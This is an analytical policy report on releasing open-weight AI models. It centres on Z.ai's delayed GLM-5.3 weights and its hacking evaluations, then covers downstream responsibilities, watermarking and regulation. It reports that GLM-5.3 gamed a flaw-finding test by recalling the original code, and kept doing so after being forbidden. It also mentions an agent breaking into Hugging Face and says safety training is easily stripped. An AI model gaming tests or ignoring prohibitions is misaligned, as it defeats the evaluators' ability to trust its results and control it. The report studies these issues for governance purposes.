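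A company that writes a rule after releasing a model is unlikely to choose one that the release would have failed. Thinking Machines published its rule on 31 July 2026, the day after it released Inkling-Small. Z.ai helped write a framework that presents its own release of GLM-5.3, three months earlier, as an example of good practice. The Centre for Future Generations had no model to release when it wrote its rule.

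### GLM-5.3 before its weights were public

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished assessing the model on 8 July, when anyone could already download it. But when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights. The company said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would wait about two weeks to release them while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

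According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from training after the costly first stage. The card describes hacking ability as emerging "faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai had trained for part of this ability by letting the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that both accounts could be true, because Z.ai meant to reward the model for finding flaws and it became far better at exploiting them than the company had intended.

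The model card gives these results from Z.ai's own tests, with OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Success at finding known flaws, over 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a full exploit, over 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Tasks solved out of 869, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 293 |

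GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best hosted models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai's testing seems sound on at least one point that outsiders can check, since Z.ai scored Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench and CAISI had independently measured 32%.

Z.ai also tried the model on real software, with help from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies. They confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. Z.ai started a public ledger for the coordinated disclosure of such flaws. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according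 to an article on traeai.

KrASIA reports that at first only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive security functions. Z.ai then opened its API more widely while still withholding the weights. This matches the usual order of a staged release, except that Z.ai didn't announce a hosted customisation step. During the same two weeks, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. If Flash had learned many of the same hacking skills, the delay limited access to those skills less than it appeared to.

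A researcher at Concordia AI welcomed the delay, saying in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds before. The praise is fair, although Concordia later became Z.ai's co-author. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page on 17 August and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

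Z.ai had built three layers of safeguards. It screened requests to the API, checked the purpose of a task while the model reasoned, and trained the model to refuse. The company acknowledged in August that only the refusal training would still work after the weights were open, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

### What outside testers found afterwards

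EvoLink reported that Z.ai planned to publish the weights around 28 August. All four main outside assessments came out after that date. CAISI published the first on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic followed with its own test results on 29 September. GLM-5.3 completed 50 exploits from start to finish in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the hosted model whose abilities had caused alarm in April. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser, and showed in an isolated environment that a complete attack worked.

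On this test, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview within about five months. In Anthropic's assessment, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people.

Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular reported on in late October. Each required a model to plan and link several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It moved between machines inside the simulated networks and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025, and GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled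 tests, researchers say* (2026).

On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This result agrees with Z.ai's ExploitBench scores.

The safeguards left in the weights gave little protection, because simple techniques usually defeated them in Anthropic's tests and the model refused none of Irregular's tasks.

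Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the high scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot what had changed. The model repeatedly did this even when Irregular forbade it. Z.ai had restricted internet access during its CyberGym test, but that doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Memory can't easily explain how GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws, so its skill at finding flaws is probably real even if its CyberGym score is somewhat inflated.

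Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its report contrasted GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own, better protected products. Z.ai had a commercial interest too. It said that by 16 September, security had become the first specialised market to bring it substantial revenue, and 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work. Anthropic's conflict of interest matters little for its findings on capability, because CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute reached similar conclusions. Its claim about the effect on attackers is less certain, because it depends on how many attackers will use the model and what they could have done without it.

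Z.ai doesn't seem to have answered Anthropic directly. When 证券时报 covered the assessment the next day, it set Anthropic's criticism against the three layers that Z.ai had described in August and quoted no new reply. Z.ai's closest answer may be the framework it co-wrote in November. In it, Z.ai and its co-authors concede that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for hosted models, because people can undo safety training.

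Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lambert's view that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions. But attackers who run a private copy leave no record with Z.ai, and investigators often can't tell which model helped with an attack. A month is also a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out, discovered and traced.

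### What two weeks could achieve

The delay let Z.ai's partners use GLM-5.3 before criminals could download it. It also gave software maintainers time to start fixing the flaws the model had found, an average of nine in each of the 269 projects. Some maintainers could probably fix theirs in two weeks, but users still had to install the updates.

Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a fix every 30 days. Then 28% would have it after two weeks, 88% after 90 days, and 98% after the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. This rate is hypothetical, and real rates vary enormously between a browser that updates itself and a hospital scanner. But at any plausible rate, two weeks protects only a minority of slow-moving systems. Fixes can also help attackers target computers that have not yet received them, as the Firefox experiment with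 GLM-5.3 showed.

The choice of partners limited the benefit further. The partners named in Z.ai's launch coverage are all Chinese, while Google, Microsoft and Apple maintain the best-known products on its list of affected software. Those companies could have used Z.ai's ledger to get in touch with the people who found the flaws, but not to find other flaws that someone else would later discover with GLM-5.3.

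Two weeks was enough time for the British and American institutes to report on GLM-5.3 and let the public know what was coming before the weights were due, but apparently neither did. They had reported on Kimi K3 within a week of its hosted launch, before its weights were out. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 arrived about 20 days after the planned release of the weights, hardly sooner than its assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights were released without a delay.

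The delay did not make the weights less capable. Z.ai could use the time to train the model to refuse more requests, but people remove that kind of safeguard. Z.ai could have made a larger difference earlier. The new abilities came from further training on top of GLM-5.2, so Z.ai might have built a public version without the hacking practice and kept the full model on its servers. It is unclear whether that version would have been much safer, because training a model to write better software also tends to make it better at attacking software.

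Someone else could also have tried to repeat the training, starting from GLM-5.2's weights, which were already public and free to use under the MIT licence. The expensive part was building the practice environments. Z.ai needed so many that it had AI agents build some of them. A large company or a government could attempt this, but most criminals could not. Most criminals also could not run GLM-5.3 at home, because its 753 billion weights would fill at least ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at one byte per weight. They could, however, rent the machines or use one of the 37 compressed versions that other people had posted on Hugging Face.

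Holding back weights for two weeks doesn't necessarily cost a developer much. Z.ai could sell hosted access throughout, and no other company could yet undercut it by hosting the same model. Moonshot had also held back Kimi K3's weights for eleven days, though it presented the delay less as a safety measure. A short delay by itself is therefore weak evidence of caution. Z.ai's use of the time is better evidence, and the vetted access and the ledger count in its favour.

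### What would have stopped the release

Z.ai announced the safety tests and a release date for the weights at the same time. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Both statements describe work that Z.ai had to finish, but neither specifies a test result that would have made it cancel the release. The company may have set such a limit internally. Without a public limit, outsiders can't tell whether a test could have changed the decision or only improved the documentation.

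The three decision rules don't settle the matter either. A supporter of the release could call GLM-5.3 green, because hosted models were better at exploiting flaws, running it took a lot of hardware, and defenders would benefit from it too. A critic could call it yellow, because a modified copy would give anyone with rented machines an ability that no open-weight model had offered before. Both would be applying the framework correctly, and so would someone who thought the unpatched flaws made society too fragile for the release.

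A numerical limit would have forced a choice, but the result would have depended on which models GLM-5.3 was compared with. If Z.ai had promised to stop when a modified copy could complete attacks that no open-weight model had completed, GLM-5.3 would almost certainly have failed, since Kimi K3 had never run its own code on an ExploitBench task. If Z.ai had promised only to stay behind the best hosted models at exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 would have passed easily.

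A limit based on readiness might have suited this case better. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once maintainers had fixed, say, 90% of the 1,097 more serious flaws, or after 90 days if some maintainers never responded, and tracked progress in its own ledger. Researchers and small companies would have waited up to eleven weeks longer for the model, but the length of the delay would have depended on fixes that made people safer.

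## Duties after release and who carries them

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, other people could decide how to change the model, where to host it and what to use it for. A developer still has duties after release, but it shares them with people it may not know.

### From the developer to the user

In April 2024 the nonprofit Partnership on AI held a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub on who should do what to make open models safer. The nonprofit's resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, uses the term "value chain" for the businesses and people a model passes through. The nonprofit's expanded checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published in November 2024, gives examples of each role, including Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for medicine.

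Suppose a software firm downloads Meditron from Hugging Face and builds an app that answers patients' questions.

| Who | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Meta) | Public derivatives and complaints, but not private use | Its next version and its documentation | Its own distribution of Llama |
| Hosting platform (Hugging Face) | Uploaded files and accounts, and requests if it runs the model itself | Warnings and search results | Downloads from its site |
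| Fine-tuner (Meditron's makers) | Their training examples and test results | The weights of their version | Their own distribution of Meditron |
| Application maker | Patients' questions and the app's answers | Filters, instructions and the choice of model | A user's access, or the whole app |
| User (a patient) | The answers and what comes of them | Their own questions | Their own use |

If a medical app built on a fine-tuned version of Llama recommends an adult dose for a child, the app's maker can block questions about doses the same day. Repairing the model takes longer, because someone has to work out whether the fault came from Llama or from the medical fine-tuning. If it came from Llama, many other models built on Llama may share it, but Meta will probably hear about it only if someone reports it.

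The chain gives much less protection against deliberate misuse. Someone who downloads an image generator, trains it on sexual pictures and runs it at home is the fine-tuner, application maker and user all at once. The Partnership on AI uses fake sexual images as an example. It suggests that developers screen their training data, hosts remove models tailored to make such images, and social networks limit the images' spread, but none of these groups can see the images being made.

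A host that runs models on its own servers can monitor requests much as application makers can. A host that only supplies files can suspend people who upload harmful models, but it has less control over those who download them. Hosts could review every model before publishing it, though the Partnership warns that this would hinder developers who revise their models often and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* reports about 1.6 million AI-related repositories on the site, so GitHub has an interest in avoiding such reviews.

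### What the original developer can still do

The Partnership on AI lists 15 safety measures and names the developer as a main actor for 12 of them. Ten of the 15 are preventive, and most of those must happen before release. Afterwards, the developer can still do six useful things.

A developer can publish its model's test results and known faults, but few do. In *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) examined models on Hugging Face that seemed ready to use, and found that about 15.9% came with documentation of their test performance and 2.2% with documentation of their risks. Among 789 entries on a popular leaderboard, the higher-scoring models were less likely to have their risks documented.

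Lack of time is a common reason for poor documentation. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use models in their software. About 64% of the publishers who answered the question said that deadlines always or often prevented complete documentation, while only 13% said the same of worries about helping competitors. This supports the idea that time pressure reduces care, although the survey doesn't show how many of the deadlines came from competition. Only about 7% of the invited publishers took part.

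The developer can also take reports, which requires an address that people can find and someone to investigate what arrives. These reports matter because, according to a Partnership on AI review of 13 developers, more is now known about how people use these models, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

When a report is correct, the developer can warn users and issue a corrected version, but neither reliably reaches derivative models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one small language model stored in an older file format that can hide malicious code. The model appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications. People had also made 24 fine-tuned versions of it, and only four had moved to a safer format. Converting a file is easier than retraining a model, so corrections to a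 model's behaviour probably spread even less.

People who build on a model often don't know where it came from. Ajibode and colleagues found that fewer than a third of each group they surveyed had managed to trace a model's ancestry. Respondents who suspected a flaw in a base model mostly tested their own product's behaviour instead of systematically checking what it was built on. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the resulting choice between deploying, blocking and patching a fine-tuned model of uncertain safety. It proposes a patch that needs no further training, which could help organisations that can't afford to retrain a model.

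Developers can make such warnings more useful by tracking public derivatives. The same paper found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models, too many for most developers to test. Testing the most downloaded ones and contacting their makers would be more realistic.

A developer can stop distributing a faulty version and ask hosts to do the same. The Partnership recommends deciding in advance what would justify this. The developer should leave an explanation online, because people who already have the file need to know what is wrong with it.

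### How watermarks and fingerprints work

Many copies carry no label, so a developer needs another way to recognise its model or the text and images it produces. A watermark marks the output. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half, with a new division at each step. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates:

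z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, so z is usually close to 0. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7. Ordinary text would score that high by chance less than once in ten million tries. If someone rewrites half of the text and half of the new tokens are green, the total falls to about 120 green tokens and z falls to 2.8. Roughly one ordinary text in 400 scores that high, so anyone who treated that score as proof would accuse many innocent people.

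Users of open weights can avoid this kind of watermark without rewriting the text. Casper and colleagues point out that the watermark depends on the software that picks each token, which users can replace.

A fingerprint marks the model itself. A developer can train the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret phrase, or add a faint pattern to the weights that only the developer knows how to find. In 2024 the Partnership on AI considered it technically infeasible to embed watermarks directly in a language model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe several newer methods, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging models can make many marks undetectable. Someone can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which copies abilities but not the marked weights.

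Researchers can sometimes tell that one model descends from another by comparing their weights, even if neither carries a mark. Comparing 2,700 derivatives with four base models takes 10,800 comparisons. Comparing every pair of derivatives to reconstruct the whole family tree takes about 3.6 million. Merged models, which have more than one parent, are also hard to trace with current methods.

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the model, not the person using it, because everyone downloads the same file. It could help a developer find unlabelled derivatives on a hosting site, but it couldn't reveal who made an image at home. Developers of image and video models have reported little work on either tool. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of six such models linked to deepfakes and found no mention of ways to trace the models.

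### Who answers for the harm

*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), a paper on the ethics of language technology, draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on responsibility in computing. Many people help build a computer system, so it is often unclear who should answer for it, and software developers tend to dislike taking responsibility for their tools.

Some people think whoever misuses or deploys a model should answer for the harm. Eiras and colleagues would protect developers from liability for illegal uses unless the model was developed in a way that encourages them. They want good practice to remain voluntary because they fear regulation would suppress a fragile open-source community. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a duty to control later uses would be very hard, if not impossible, for open developers to meet. It seems unfair to blame developers for acts they can't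 see or prevent. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) adds that some uses and faults come to light only after release, however carefully the developer tested.

People who hold the developer responsible can argue that it knew it would lose control of the weights and published them anyway. An application maker can test a medical app before patients use it, but when someone misuses a model at home, the developer may have been the only one who could have made the model safer. A precaution taken during training also reaches every copy of the original model, whereas thousands of application makers would each have to add a later one themselves.

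These positions can be reconciled, because blaming one person doesn't require excusing another. A blackmailer who makes fake sexual images is fully responsible for the blackmail, but the developer can still be at fault if it knowingly left abusive pictures in the training data to save a week. The developer should answer for its precautions, not for every harm that follows. Its responsibility is greatest when the harm was foreseeable, a precaution was practical and nobody later in the chain was likely to catch the problem. It is less responsible for the wrong dose in the medical app, because the app's maker should have tested for that.

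Kapoor and colleagues also ask developers to state which safety practices they carry out and which they leave to others. Henderson and Lemley report that Stability AI told the US government it disclosed known risks so that deployers could decide on further precautions. This division of work is reasonable when the deployer is a business with its own testers, but it does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

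Researchers are split too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked specialists in language technology whether it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Overall, 59% agreed (74% of women and 53% of men), but only 41% thought governments should regulate such systems. The question about ethics didn't define "easily" or mention open weights, and the survey was done before ChatGPT came out.

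Concern about misuse doesn't always lead to action. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), another survey of language researchers, 31.8% said they took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their greatest worry (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use and misuse were the two most common answers, at about 10% each.

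*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports interviews with 17 developers in the United States and Europe that show how responsibility can be lost between developers and the people who use their models. One developer saw no need to report gender bias because the training data was public and other people might already be studying it. Another told users to check the model's quality themselves in their final application. A third pasted the same disclaimer into every model card and explained, "we just provide the files." The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, but bias goes untested if the developer expects the application maker to test for it and the application maker assumes the developer already has.

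### What software security learned

Computer security went through similar arguments. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how people who found flaws in the late 1980s and 1990s shared them through email lists and online magazines. Immediate publication alerted everyone, including attackers. Coordinated disclosure gradually became the norm, and many companies now employ staff to handle reports of flaws or run programmes that pay for them.

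The security field also slowed down. According to Hall and colleagues, some systems were built too quickly and tested too little, with serious consequences, so security specialists learned to distrust designs that hadn't been tested for a long time. In 2002, for example, after several damaging computer worms, Microsoft halted most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and look for flaws.

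Maintaining open-source software took money as well as good intentions. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL to encrypt traffic, but only a handful of people maintained it. Large technology companies then began paying, through the Linux Foundation, for work on OpenSSL and similar projects.

This history suggests that a competitive industry can learn to take more care. However, Hall and colleagues acknowledge that security never developed as fast as AI is developing now. Insecure software also hurt its buyers, who could demand something better, while many victims of a misused model are not its developer's customers.

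Coordinated disclosure works less well for weights. If a researcher finds an easy way to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and gives Z.ai 90 days' private notice, Z.ai can use that time to improve its next model, but the published one will still be as easy to alter when the notice ends. Researchers may also not know whom to warn. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds that a model has memorised private records should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. The interests of these three parties may conflict.

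A closer precedent is the release of supposedly anonymous data. Companies including AOL and Netflix published records about their users with the names removed, and researchers then managed to identify some of those users. Nobody could take the data back. Hall and colleagues think organisations have since become less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it. In that case, the lasting improvement was more caution before publication.

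### Companies and volunteers

The interviews in *Navigating Uncertainties* show how much a team's resources affect its ability to test a model and describe its risks. One industry team had an ethics group that tried to provoke offensive answers and helped write the section on risks. An academic team could only test its model informally, and felt able to give little more than a general warning that such models make things up.

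A volunteer can still name the base model, say what they tested and what they didn't, use a safe file format, give a contact address and take down a version with a serious fault. Most of this takes only hours. Monitoring derivatives, running a reporting service and maintaining old versions need permanent staff, so it is reasonable to expect them of Meta or Alibaba but not of a student.

Hosts and larger organisations can make the small duties easier. Ajibode and colleagues recommend mandatory model cards with templates that flag misplaced information. *Navigating Uncertainties* suggests notifying people who build on a model whenever its documentation changes. The Linux Foundation has set up the Appia Foundation to write common specifications for assessing AI products, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications*.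 These could spare small developers from answering each customer's questions in a different format.

Duties should also depend on what the model can do. In its guidance, the Partnership on AI asks more of developers whose models are more capable or more widely available. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model to write stories can reasonably skip expensive tests of whether it can help with weapons. But a small laboratory that trains a model to design viruses can't reasonably skip them, because a lack of money doesn't make the model less dangerous. If the laboratory can't pay for the tests or find someone to run them, it should keep the weights private.

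## Rules and agreements that would reward careful release

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals usually bears the expense of the extra time by itself. Governments, customers and the developers themselves could change that by penalizing untested releases or rewarding tested ones.

### Why a shared testing period removes the penalty for waiting

Much of what a developer loses by waiting goes to rivals that don't wait. If all developers have to wait equally long, that part of the loss disappears.

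Suppose two developers have equally good open-weight models and compete for business worth 100. If they release together, each gets 50. If one releases six weeks earlier, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Testing a model before release costs a developer 4, while skipping the tests costs it 10 in later lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows what one developer earns.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
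|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 40 | 70 |
| Developer tests first | 16 | 46 |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release now and earn 40 each. A rule that forced both to test would raise that to 46 each. For developers to follow the rule, the expected penalty must be more than 24, which is what a developer gains by releasing early while its rival tests. If enforcers catch only half of those who break the rule, the penalty itself must be more than 48.

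This arrangement can fail if a third developer isn't bound by the rule. Suppose early releasers share 80 and late ones share 20. If the outsider releases at once while the other two test, those two earn 6 each, compared with about 23 each if there were no agreement and all three released at once. Either member could raise its earnings from 6 to 30 by breaking the agreement.

One early release also weakens the safety argument for waiting, because the members can say that their own models would now add little risk.

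A developer that stays out of an agreement to delay releases weakens it less if its model is clearly worse or customers have some reason to avoid it. The agreement therefore needs to include only developers whose models are close substitutes. For open-weight models, those still include several Chinese companies. Competitors that privately agree to delay their products may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to set or approve the waiting period.

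### Where Europe's exemption for open models ends

Under the EU AI Act, developers that publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They still have to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy.

This exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The exemption rewards transparency, but publishing weights doesn't reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Act's preamble adds that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release,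 so early notice is especially useful for open models.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with little revenue can still face a large fine.

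Developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code calls for testers to match the abilities of realistic attackers, which for open weights should include tampering with the model. It also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for testing. This is close to a shared minimum period, and longer than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for implementing reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

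The law could miss dangerous models because it relies on the amount of computation used in training. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, which is typical. That is less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but first it has to learn that the model is dangerous.

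Developers can also try to avoid the law by excluding Europeans. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld the right to use its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, although they can still get the files. If a released model proves dangerous, the Commission can order its developer to withdraw or recall it, but this won't remove private copies. The threat of a fine therefore has little effect on the safety of open weights unless it makes developers more careful before release.

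A second European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of software and connected devices. It creates a category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that support free software for commercial use without selling it themselves. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators can't fine them. Manufacturers have had to report such flaws since 11 September 2026. The stewards' duties, like most of the Act, apply from 11 December 2027.

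It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software under this law. Even if it does, the law only covers whether attackers can break into a product, so a model that is excellent at hacking other systems could comply. The steward category is more useful as a pattern for AI rules, because it places obligations on nonprofits without threatening to bankrupt them. The Act also requires manufacturers to check the open-source components in their products, which gives them a reason to choose a well-documented model.

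### Chinese guidance and Chinese incentives

China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. A company may therefore need a security assessment for its chatbot, but apparently not for publishing the same model's weights for foreigners.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, that flaws in an open-source model can spread to products built on it and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores the warning faces no set penalty. It could become more important, since TC260's earlier guidance on the security of generative AI services became a national standard.

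Other Chinese policies increase the reward for releasing quickly. In a joint report, the chairmen of two US House committees write that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *Two Loops*, a paper for a US commission on relations with China, describes how wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users (Luong, 2026). A developer that releases late misses some of that benefit.

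The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That could delay some open releases, though the purpose would be to keep an advantage rather than to allow more time for testing.

### Why American testing leaves out open models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for testing advanced AI models before release. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework would exclude open models. It is voluntary and covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release, during which the developer keeps the model in secure storage, limits employees' access and logs who uses it. The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting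 open models after release.

This arrangement gives companies an odd incentive to publish a model's weights rather than host it. Only companies that plan to host are asked to wait 30 days, even though a hosted model is the only kind they could repair later. Thirty days is about twice as long as Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3.

The exclusion may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), published the day after the Axios report, says officials told AI companies that they were considering adding open models. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so officials could change the rule without the public finding out.

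The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exclusion, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and that treating them identically would create "paperwork without producing equal protection". This is a good argument against applying the same post-release rules to open models, because their developers can't monitor or update other people's copies, but it is weak as an argument against testing before release. Until it is published, an open model is a private file on its developer's computers, and officials could test it just as they would a closed one.

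The framework's reliance on cooperation is a better reason for doubt. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If the United States extended the framework to open models, companies such as Nvidia might wait 30 days while their Chinese rivals did not. The delay would matter most to an American developer whose model was only slightly better than the Chinese ones.

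### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

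| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Shared dates help a little, because no signatory falls behind the other five by hiring an auditor. But the deadlines don't include a minimum testing period, and Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. So a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a model the next day without breaking its promises.

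The controls also seem to be aimed at a problem other than tampering. They should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. This describes accidents such as OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face. An auditor could check for such behaviour without considering what a criminal could do with the weights.

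The Accord covers part of the open-weight market, since Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish some open-weight models, but it doesn't cover Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Thinking Machines. Those six have no common duty to hire an auditor. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to any of them that offers a large enough model in Europe, wherever the company is based. California's frontier AI law of 2025 was written to cover open models too, but its heaviest duties are for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can be careful without signing the Accord, as Thinking Machines was when it brought in four outside organisations to test Inkling before the Accord existed.

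Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has considered making the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could add the penalty an agreement needs, but companies could still release models early unless the Accord also required them to complete certain tests first.

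### What buyers choose

Customers could reward careful developers without a new law, if they cared enough about testing. The House chairmen's report, published on 20 November 2026, suggests that many don't. It examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's report concludes that cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models are driving adoption.

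IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash has downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and used 25 model families. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July that a Moonshot model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", according to Fortune (2026).

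None of these reasons concerns how carefully the developer tested the model before release. The three companies aren't a random sample. The committees chose them because they used Chinese models, and the chairmen want Americans to use fewer of those models. But supporters of open models give similar reasons. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, mentioned lower costs when it urged lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

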